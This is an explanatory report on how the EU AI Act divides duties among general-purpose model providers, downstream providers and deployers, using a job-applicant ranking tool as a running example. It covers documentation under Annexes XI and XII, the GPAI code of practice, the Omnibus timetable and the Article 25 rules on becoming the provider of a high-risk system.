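# How the EU AI Act divides duties between general-purpose AI model providers and the businesses that build on their models

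## Who is a model provider, a downstream provider and a deployer under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that end in August 2028. It covers companies anywhere in the world that supply AI on the EU market and organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work. It also covers suppliers and users elsewhere when someone in the EU uses their systems' output. Like the EU's older laws on toys or lifts, it places most duties on whoever brings a product to market.

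European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that has since been updated, explains why the law has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rules in 2021 that sorted AI systems by the risk they pose. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those sold by OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which the Act regulates by capability. When one company builds a product on another company's model, both sets of rules apply, and a different company is responsible for complying with each.

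In a common supply chain, a model company sells access to its general-purpose model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive answers. A software firm uses the API to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool under its own name. A retailer buys the tool and uses the rankings in hiring. In the Act's terms, the model company is a model provider, the software firm is a downstream provider and the retailer is a deployer.

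### Models and systems

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and a system is the working product around it. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

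The formal definitions are in Article 3, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems.

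That second definition sets no numerical threshold, which leaves a company with a mid-sized model unsure whether the model qualifies. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset takes roughly that much compute. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, since a model above the threshold may do only one thing well and a model below it may do many.

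A general-purpose AI system, such as an all-round chatbot, is one that contains a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. The applicant-ranking tool doesn't qualify because its maker built it for a single job.

The line between model and system may be hard to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that terms coined for early machine learning fit poorly when regulators apply them to large language models. The European Commission says that an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be a system, because it usually has some interface, so both sets of rules apply. The Commission says only "typically" because the Act does not define agents. The line is easy to draw for a product like the ranking tool, but harder when a model company offers search, memory and other tools through the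 same API as its model, because it is then arguably already selling much of a system.

### The three roles

Article 3(3) uses "provider" for suppliers of both models and systems, which causes much confusion. A provider is a person or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A body also becomes a provider by "putting into service" a system under its own name, which includes building one for its own use.

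A model provider is the company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include supply through an API, downloads, cloud services and building the model into the company's own app. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a service the company offers to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The model company in the example is therefore a model provider as soon as it opens its API to EU customers, even though no customer receives a copy of the model.

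The Act's rules on models apply only to providers. The Act has importers, distributors and deployers of AI systems, but no such roles for models. For example, according to the European Commission, an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and need not check whether the model complies. A business that retrains someone else's model can become a model provider itself, but under the Commission's interpretation this happens only if the modification is very large.

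The software firm is a downstream provider, which Article 3(68) defines as a provider of an AI system "which integrates an AI model". The model can be the provider's own or come from another company under a contract.

Under the Act, a business that builds a product on another company's model and supplies it under its own name is a provider. Many such firms would call themselves deployers, because in software engineering to deploy a model is to put it into a live product. If the product is high-risk, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. A deployer has far fewer duties. The label "downstream provider" matters mainly because a firm with that status can expect to receive documentation about the model. The firm's own duties come from being the provider of a system and depend on that system's risk class.

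A deployer, under Article 3(4), is a person, company or public authority "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the example, the deployer is the retailer rather than the individual recruiter, who works under the retailer's authority. The job applicants are "affected persons" and have no duties under the Act.

One company can hold several of these roles at once. A company that trains a model and sells its own chatbot built on it is both a model provider and a downstream provider, and if its staff use the chatbot at work, it is also a deployer. If the retailer had its own engineers build a ranking tool on the API instead of using the software firm, it would be both provider and deployer of that tool, because it would be putting a system into service for its own use. It is safer to determine a company's role from what it does with a particular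 product than from its type of business. The role can also change after the sale, for instance if the retailer puts its own brand on the tool or uses it for a new purpose.

### Risk classes for systems, and a separate track for models

The Act sorts systems into four levels. The top level covers prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, has applied only since 2 December 2026.

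High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties of any AI systems that companies may lawfully sell. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. AI in medical devices is the usual example. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement, credit and employment. A system used in one of these areas for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk under Article 6(2).

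The European Commission's draft guidance treats a tool that scores and ranks job candidates as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, because recruiters rely on the scores as a primary input to their decisions. The tool remains high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never a system that profiles people. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Employment Spotlight* (2026), concludes that this rules out the exemption for a large share of personnel software, because such software is designed to evaluate individuals from their personal data. A tool that only files CVs in a searchable database, without scoring anyone, could still qualify.

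Some systems that are not high-risk have only transparency duties, under Article 50. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. High-risk systems can carry these duties too, as a chatbot that interviews and scores applicants would. All other systems, about 85% by an estimate from the time of the proposal, have no specific requirements. Providers and deployers of any system do have a duty under Article 4 to help their staff understand AI, though lawmakers softened it in 2026.

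Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose models separately from this ladder. Every model provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. A higher tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce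 systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A product's risk class does not depend on the tier of the model it is built on. The ranking tool is high-risk whether it runs on a small model or the most capable one available, and a spelling checker does not become high-risk by running on a model with systemic risk.

### The timetable and the Omnibus

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would need. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, cite that delay and slow preparations in the member states as reasons to amend the Act. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards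 were ready, with final cut-off dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The adopted text makes those cut-offs the fixed start dates, 16 and 12 months after the original ones.

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it was published on 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The table follows the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

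| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties, including fines; transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
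| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The grace period for older models covers more releases than the table suggests, because the European Commission treats every version that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model. A release with a new name in late 2026 may therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025, which would give its provider until August 2027 to comply.

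Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software firm sells its ranking tool before 2 December 2027 and does not change the design afterwards, the high-risk duties do not apply to the tool. If the firm later moves the tool to a newer underlying model, the duties will apply only if that counts as a significant change.

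### What binds, what interprets and what is voluntary

The Act binds companies directly, but the Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. They explain how the Commission interprets the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The guidelines still matter in practice, especially for model providers, because the Commission's AI Office supervises those companies and the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its guidelines for general-purpose models. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's interpretation for high-risk systems as well.

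Some of this guidance has come late. Article 6(5) required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. According to a footnote in that draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), there will be separate guidelines on Article 25, which governs how responsibility moves along the supply chain. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before those duties began (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

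Codes of practice are voluntary. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI code) dates from 10 July 2025. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission and the AI Board of member states confirmed on 1 August 2025 that it is an adequate way for model providers to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means and persuade the Commission that these are adequate. Signing does not bring a legal presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards do that, European Parliament Research notes, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. A second voluntary code, from 2026, covers marking and labelling AI-generated content.

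## What must a model provider tell the businesses that build on its model?

The software firm in the hiring example is responsible for its ranking tool, but another company trained the model inside it. The firm can send the model requests and study the answers, but it cannot inspect the training data or read the model company's internal test reports. Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires model providers to document their models for the firms that build on them, which gives those firms some of the information they lack.

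Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model provider must draw up this documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to providers of AI systems "who intend to integrate" the model. Because of the word "intend", a firm still choosing between models has the same right to it as an existing customer. The firm should not have to ask, because the provider must make the documentation available proactively, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Omnibus did not change Article 53.

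Point (a) of the same paragraph requires a fuller set of technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request.

### A minimum list and a general test

The documentation for downstream providers must contain at least the items listed in Annex XII. It must also give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. Documentation that describes the model well is still inadequate if it leaves a firm unable to complete the paperwork the Act requires of it.

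How much information a firm needs from the model provider to comply with the Act depends on what it is building. The maker of a spelling checker has almost no duties under the Act, so a short document is enough. The maker of the ranking tool needs far more, because it has to manage risks, write technical documentation and explain the tool's limits to its users. Article 53 does not settle whether the provider must write for the customer that needs the most information or may issue one general document and answer questions.

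Recital 101 supports a broad reading of the duty. It bases the duty on downstream providers' need to understand models, both to build them into products and to meet their obligations under the AI Act or other regulations. The article, however, covers only obligations under the AI Act. The recital also calls for "proportionate" measures, and a recital can't create a duty that the articles lack. A model provider could therefore decline to help with, say, a customer's data protection paperwork.

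The duty in Article 53(1)(b) also applies "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information, including trade secrets. Those words come before both the general test and the reference to Annex XII, so a provider might cite them to withhold an item on the Annex XII list. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement to include the listed items "at a minimum", and the limit probably matters more when a customer asks for information beyond the list. The article has no rule for weighing the customer's need against the provider's secret.

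In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to go through the Act's requirements for a hiring tool much like the one in the example. They accept that trade-secret limits may be proportionate, but argue that the limits leave a firm with less evidence to show that its product complies.

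### Annex XII, item by item

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven items, eight in a general description of the model and three on its elements and development.

The software firm would probably start with the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into. If the provider describes a model for translation and summarising, the firm knows that scoring people is outside the intended use and that it will need strong evidence of its own to use the model that way. If the acceptable use policy forbids automated hiring decisions, the firm needs a different model or written permission. The licence determines whether the firm may modify the model, host it or resell access to it.

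The release date helps a firm work out whether it can already insist on the rest of the documentation, because older models have a grace period. The distribution methods, such as an API or a download, show who controls changes. With an API, the model company can update or withdraw the model while the ranking tool is in use, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same until the firm replaces it.

The provider must also explain how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and give the versions of the relevant software. For example, a ranking tool might let the model search a retailer's personnel database, and the firm has to know how that connection works before it can secure it. The firm will also need these details for its own file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the maker of a high-risk system must document, including the system's interactions with other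 hardware and software and the versions of relevant software.

Knowing a model's architecture and number of parameters is more useful to a firm that runs the model itself than to one that uses an API, because size largely determines what hardware a firm must buy or rent to run the model. Learning that a large language model is a transformer tells a firm very little, because that is the standard design.

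Annex XII lists the modality and format of inputs and outputs twice, the second time with their maximum size. Modality means the kind of data, such as text or images, so the firm can use this information to check whether the model can read a scanned CV. The maximum size, often called the context window, limits how much the model can process at once. If a long CV exceeds the limit and the software cuts off the end, the applicant gets no credit for anything in the missing part. The firm has to design and test its software with this limit in mind.

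The technical means of integration cover instructions for use, infrastructure and tools. For an API, most of this is developer documentation that model companies publish anyway to win customers.

The last item covers the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, where it came from and how it was curated. The maker of a hiring tool needs this to judge where bias might come from. If most of the text came from the open web, the model may have absorbed common assumptions about who does which job. Annex XII does not specify how detailed the information must be, so how much the firm can conclude depends on how specific the provider is.

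### What only the authorities see

Annex XI lists the contents of the documentation for the authorities. The table compares the two lists. Its right-hand column follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024).

| Information about the model | For downstream providers (Annex XII) | For authorities, on request (Annex XI) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
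| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Input and output formats | Yes, with maximum size | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software; software versions | Yes | Not listed |
| Technical means of integration | Yes | Yes |
| Type, provenance and curation of data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and scope of data, how the provider obtained it, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | No | Yes |
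| Training method, design choices and the reasons for them | No | Yes |
| Training compute, training time and energy use | No | Yes |
| Evaluation methods and results | No | Itemised only for models with systemic risk |

Nearly everything in Annex XII, the list for downstream providers, is also in Annex XI, the list for the authorities. Annex XII is not quite the strict subset that Punzi and colleagues describe, because it adds a few practical items, such as software versions. Annex XI requires its contents "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and Annex XII has no such qualification. The provider of a small model may therefore give the authorities less than their full list, but it must give downstream providers everything on theirs.

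The last row of the table matters most to the ranking tool's maker. Article 53(1)(a) includes "the results of its evaluation" in the documentation for every model, although Annex XI itemises them only in its section on systemic risk. Annex XII has no entry for evaluation results, error rates or known failures. A firm that wants to know how often the model misreads a CV must therefore rely on the general test, which refers to "limitations", rely on what the provider chooses to publish, or measure the errors itself.

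Punzi and colleagues argue that access to the kind of information in Annex XI would let downstream providers assess and take the measures that the high-risk rules require. They base this on a close reading of the law and work with one bank, and they did not survey the documents that firms have received. Some of the withheld items would help. The model company's checks for bias in its data bear directly on whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, though energy use and training time do not.

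Even complete disclosure would leave gaps, because some risks arise only in the finished product. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a model provider cannot fully anticipate what will happen once another firm combines the model with particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. They are writing about AI agents, but the point also applies to the ranking tool, because the model company doesn't know which job criteria the software firm will use or what the retailer's applicants are like. Whether a downstream provider can prove compliance with the information it receives therefore depends partly on testing, which has its own rules.

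### The GPAI code's transparency chapter

Article 53 sets no format for the documentation, no deadline for answering a customer's questions and no period for keeping records. The transparency chapter of the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) supplies all three for companies that sign it.

A signatory must document everything covered by the code's Model Documentation Form by the time it places a model on the market, whether on the form itself or in another format. It must also publish contact details, normally on its website, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. The signatory updates the documentation when something relevant changes, including when a new version of the model comes out. It keeps earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

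The code entitles downstream providers to the most up-to-date documentation but does not require model providers to supply superseded versions. A firm whose tool still runs on an older model version would be wise to save its own copy of the documentation for that version.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has three columns of tick boxes that show whether each field is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The acceptable use policy, intended uses and type of data are among the fields for all three. The fields on required hardware and software are for downstream providers only. The fields on the training process, the reasons for design choices, compute, energy and bias detection are for authorities only.

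The form sometimes gives different readers different levels of detail. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get one of eight ranges, the highest being more than a trillion. Annex XII lists "the architecture and number of parameters", and it is doubtful whether a range satisfies that wording. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2025) finds significant omissions and misstatements in the code, some of which may create a compliance risk for a company that relies on it.

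A firm may learn little about a model's training data from the form. The signatory reports provenance by ticking boxes such as "web crawling", "user data" or "publicly available datasets", and gives a general description of curation in about 300 words. The field that covers languages, regions and subject areas is for authorities only, so if the software firm wants its tool to rank CVs written in Polish, it can't learn from the completed form whether the model company trained the model on much Polish text. Most written answers have a recommended length, and the recommended lengths for answers meant for downstream providers add up to roughly 1,100 words.

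A downstream provider can ask for more information, and a signatory must supply it if the downstream provider needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless the circumstances are exceptional. The software firm could ask about Polish, or about tests for bias against applicants with foreign names. But the signatory may still invoke trade secrecy, and the chapter has no procedure for resolving a dispute over whether the firm needs the information.

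The code is less clear about whether signatories should offer the standard documentation or wait for downstream providers to request it. The measure on contact details suggests that downstream providers will request access, but the form's introduction states that signatories should proactively make information meant for those firms available, in line with the Commission's reading of the Act. Publishing the documentation would remove the problem, but the code only encourages signatories to consider doing so.

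Authorities must always request the information, and a national authority does so through the AI Office, which states the legal basis and purpose and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. The code gives the example of an authority checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. An inspector examining the ranking tool could therefore read about the model company's bias checks in a document that the tool's maker has never seen, but confidentiality rules would limit what the inspector could pass on.

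These deadlines apply only to model companies that have signed. A company that has not signed must still satisfy Article 53, but a customer whose questions go unanswered can rely only on the general test. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend the minimum lists in Annexes XI and XII as technology develops.

### Open-source models and the public summary

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open-source models from documenting them for authorities and downstream providers. To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), and information on its architecture and use.

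Many models that people call open do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Commission requires a "truly free and open-source license" and excludes models that the provider monetises. The documentation form also separates licences that restrict a model's use, for instance on ethical grounds, from free and open-source ones. The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk, so the provider of such a model must give its customers the Annex XII documentation even if anyone can download the weights.

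A firm that builds on an exempt model loses its right to a written account of the model but can examine the model itself. Punzi and colleagues list evidence that is easier to gather from open models, such as which features of a CV affect the score, but add that these models can still be hard to interpret. The firm can also learn little from the weights about where the training data came from, which it would otherwise learn from the documentation required by Annex XII. Veale and Quintais include open-source models among the areas where the rules' unclear scope may create loopholes.

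The public summary of training content partly makes up for this. Under Article 53(1)(d), every model provider, open-source or not, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following the AI Office's template. The documentation form uses the template's definitions for its categories of data source, so the two should be easy to compare. The summary covers only training content, whereas Annex XII also includes the data for testing and validation. But anyone can read the summary, including copyright holders, job applicants and organisations that merely use a product built on the model.

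### What reaches the deployer

The retailer that buys the ranking tool has no right to the Annex XII documentation. Article 53(1)(b) covers only providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model, and the retailer is not integrating it. It would gain that right only by building its own tool on the API.

For a high-risk system, the retailer depends on the instructions for use that the software firm, as the system's provider, must write under Article 13. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and the checklist by Punzi and colleagues lists their minimum contents. The firm must give its name and contact details, the tool's intended purpose, and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it found in testing. It must describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, it must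 also report how the tool performs for particular groups of people and what input data it needs. The instructions must also cover human oversight, help with interpreting the output, planned changes, maintenance and, where relevant, logs.

These instructions contain a different kind of information from the Annex XII documentation. A retailer can use a figure for the tool's accuracy with older applicants, but has little use for the model's parameter count. The software firm must produce such accuracy figures even though Annex XII does not entitle it to any evaluation results for the underlying model. Much of what the retailer reads will therefore come from the software firm's own testing, and if the firm has misunderstood the model, the retailer has no document from the model company to check that testing against.

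The retailer may not learn whose model it is using. Article 13 requires the instructions to identify the system's provider, and the researchers added a separate checklist question on whether they also name the company behind an outside model. The software firm also cannot simply forward what it received, because the European Commission's code describes recipients of information from the documentation form as bound to respect its confidentiality.

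A rejected applicant may have a right under Article 86 to have the retailer explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, which the retailer can do only as well as the instructions it received allow.

Even that chain is incomplete, because Article 13 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027 and does not cover systems that are not high-risk. A deployer without Article 13 instructions that wants to know about the model inside a product can read the public training summary and whatever else the companies publish. It has to negotiate with its supplier for anything more.

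## When does using a general-purpose system make a business the provider of a high-risk one?

The retailer in the hiring example remains a deployer as long as it uses the ranking tool the way the software firm sold it. Article 25(1) of the Act lists what would make it a provider instead. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

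- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The Omnibus did not change this list. For hiring tools it takes effect on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

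The new provider must meet every obligation in Article 16. Its system must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must run a quality management system, keep the documentation and logs, carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system in an EU database. It must also put its name and address on the system, correct any failure to comply, prove compliance when an authority asks, and follow EU accessibility rules.

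The original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the same product for its other customers. It must usually help the new provider comply.

### Rebranding

If the retailer puts its logo on the ranking tool and offers it to its franchisees, it becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. Of the three triggers in Article 25(1), only this one comes with a mention of contracts that allocate the duties differently.

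Article 25(3) has a similar rule for physical products. Suppose a lift maker buys a high-risk AI safety component from a specialist firm. The lift maker is the provider of that component if it sells the component with the lift under its own name, or puts it into service under its own name after the lift is on the market. The rule covers only products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I.

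### Substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Whether a given change is substantial can therefore differ between systems, depending on what each provider's initial assessment covered.

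Schnurr (2026) tests these rules on invented cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, but the views are Schnurr's own.

In a case very close to the running example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the tool now has a second use listed in Annex III and relies on kinds of data that its maker never trained or validated it on. If so, the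 retailer would become the provider.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. If the retailer starts using the unaltered tool for all its vacancies, the purpose is still recruitment, but the Act has no rule for how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before it counts as changed. Retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications looks like maintenance but may shift the results for some groups. The retailer might also adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which would change who gets interviews without changing any code. The settings page suggests that the vendor foresaw such adjustments, but that helps the retailer only if the vendor's conformity assessment covered those settings.

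According to Schnurr's summary of the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a change is substantial if it takes a product beyond its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Schnurr notes that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

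The choice matters when the software firm replaces the general-purpose model inside its tool with a newer one and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. The retailer does not become a provider, because it has modified nothing. The software firm was already the provider, but it may have to assess the tool again. To avoid that, it would probably need to show that it planned for such upgrades in its first assessment, because accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements. It is unclear how specific the plan must be. The plan could hardly describe a model that did not exist yet, but it could set the tests that any new model has to pass.

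It is less clear who counts as the provider if the model company updates the model behind its API and the software firm has no say. Article 25(1) covers any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which, read literally, could include the model company. That would be odd, since the company changed its own model and may not know that the ranking tool exists. Schnurr lists how model updates interact with the systems built on them among the unsettled questions.

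An update to one system can also create risks in another that nobody has changed. In Schnurr's hospital case, a vendor recalibrates a tool that estimates surgical risk, following a change plan it declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But two other vendors' tools, which advise on anaesthetic doses and warn of deterioration on the ward, use the risk score as an input and may now be operating outside the range their makers validated. The Act's definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so it is hard to apply to a risk that comes from the combination.

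Vendors also test updates by giving the new version to a random share of users. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr finds that such a test in a live product might count either as development work or as deployment of a modified system, and that deployment could require a new conformity assessment if the product is high-risk.

### A new purpose is enough

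Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including its context and conditions. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider writes in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A business can therefore change a system's purpose without altering the software.

Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system, which its vendor does not sell as high-risk. The company builds a recruiting tool that sends the system a job description, CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

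The software firm in the running example does much the same thing, and it is a provider whether it buys access to a finished general-purpose system or a bare model. If it buys access to a system, it changes that system's purpose and Article 25(1)(c) applies. If it buys access to a model, there is no earlier system whose purpose it could change, so it is a provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3(3). The difference affects what help the firm can demand, because the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) applies only to the original providers of systems. A separate rule covers suppliers of models.

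Even a retailer with no engineers could become the provider of a high-risk system by making a general-purpose assistant its official way of ranking job applicants. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the user of a multi-purpose assistant decides what it is for, and so may take on the provider's duties when that use is high-risk.

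This fits awkwardly with a definition that depends on the provider's intentions, and the European Commission's draft guidelines put more of the responsibility on the vendor. If a vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's marketing promotes them. DLA Piper reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk, and points out that many vendors advertise theirs for HR and recruitment.

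If that passage stays in the final guidelines, it could change who the provider is. The change-of-purpose rule applies only to a system "which has not been classified as high-risk". An assistant whose purpose already includes ranking applicants would be high-risk from the start, so its vendor would be the provider and the retailer would remain a deployer. But a vendor that disputes this will not have classified its assistant as high-risk, and the quoted wording could mean either the classification the vendor made or the one it should have made. The retailer would therefore be taking a risk if it relied on the argument that the vendor should have classified the assistant as high-risk.

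### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system given a new purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk if Article 6(3) exempts it. To be exempt, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The table lists these conditions with examples adapted from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking files, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
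| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for consistency | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Pointing an official to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

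The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Adding a human reviewer does not help a provider meet them. Neither does splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses components together when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting who will do a job well is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

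Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they must record why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. They must also register the system, though the Omnibus simplifies that step. If an authority disagrees with the provider, Article 80 sets out a procedure for reclassifying the system.

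### Assistants, exams and agents

In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff screen and rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

The company may not have changed the assistant's purpose at all. Article 25(1) refers to a deployer that modifies the purpose, which suggests a decision by the organisation rather than the habits of a few employees. Still, an employer that knows about the practice and lets it continue has a weaker argument that it hasn't changed the purpose than one that has forbidden the practice.

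It is also unclear whether the use is high-risk. DLA Piper lists structuring CV data among the tasks that may fall outside the high-risk class, and a summary that only restates a CV is similar. But a summary that leaves out a qualification could lose someone an interview, so summaries may not always fall outside it. The comparisons are harder to exclude because they evaluate named people from their personal data, which looks like profiling, and are likely to influence who gets through. If the company relies on the Article 6(3) exemption, it would be sensible to write down its reasons, even though the duty to document the assessment falls on providers and the company may not be one.

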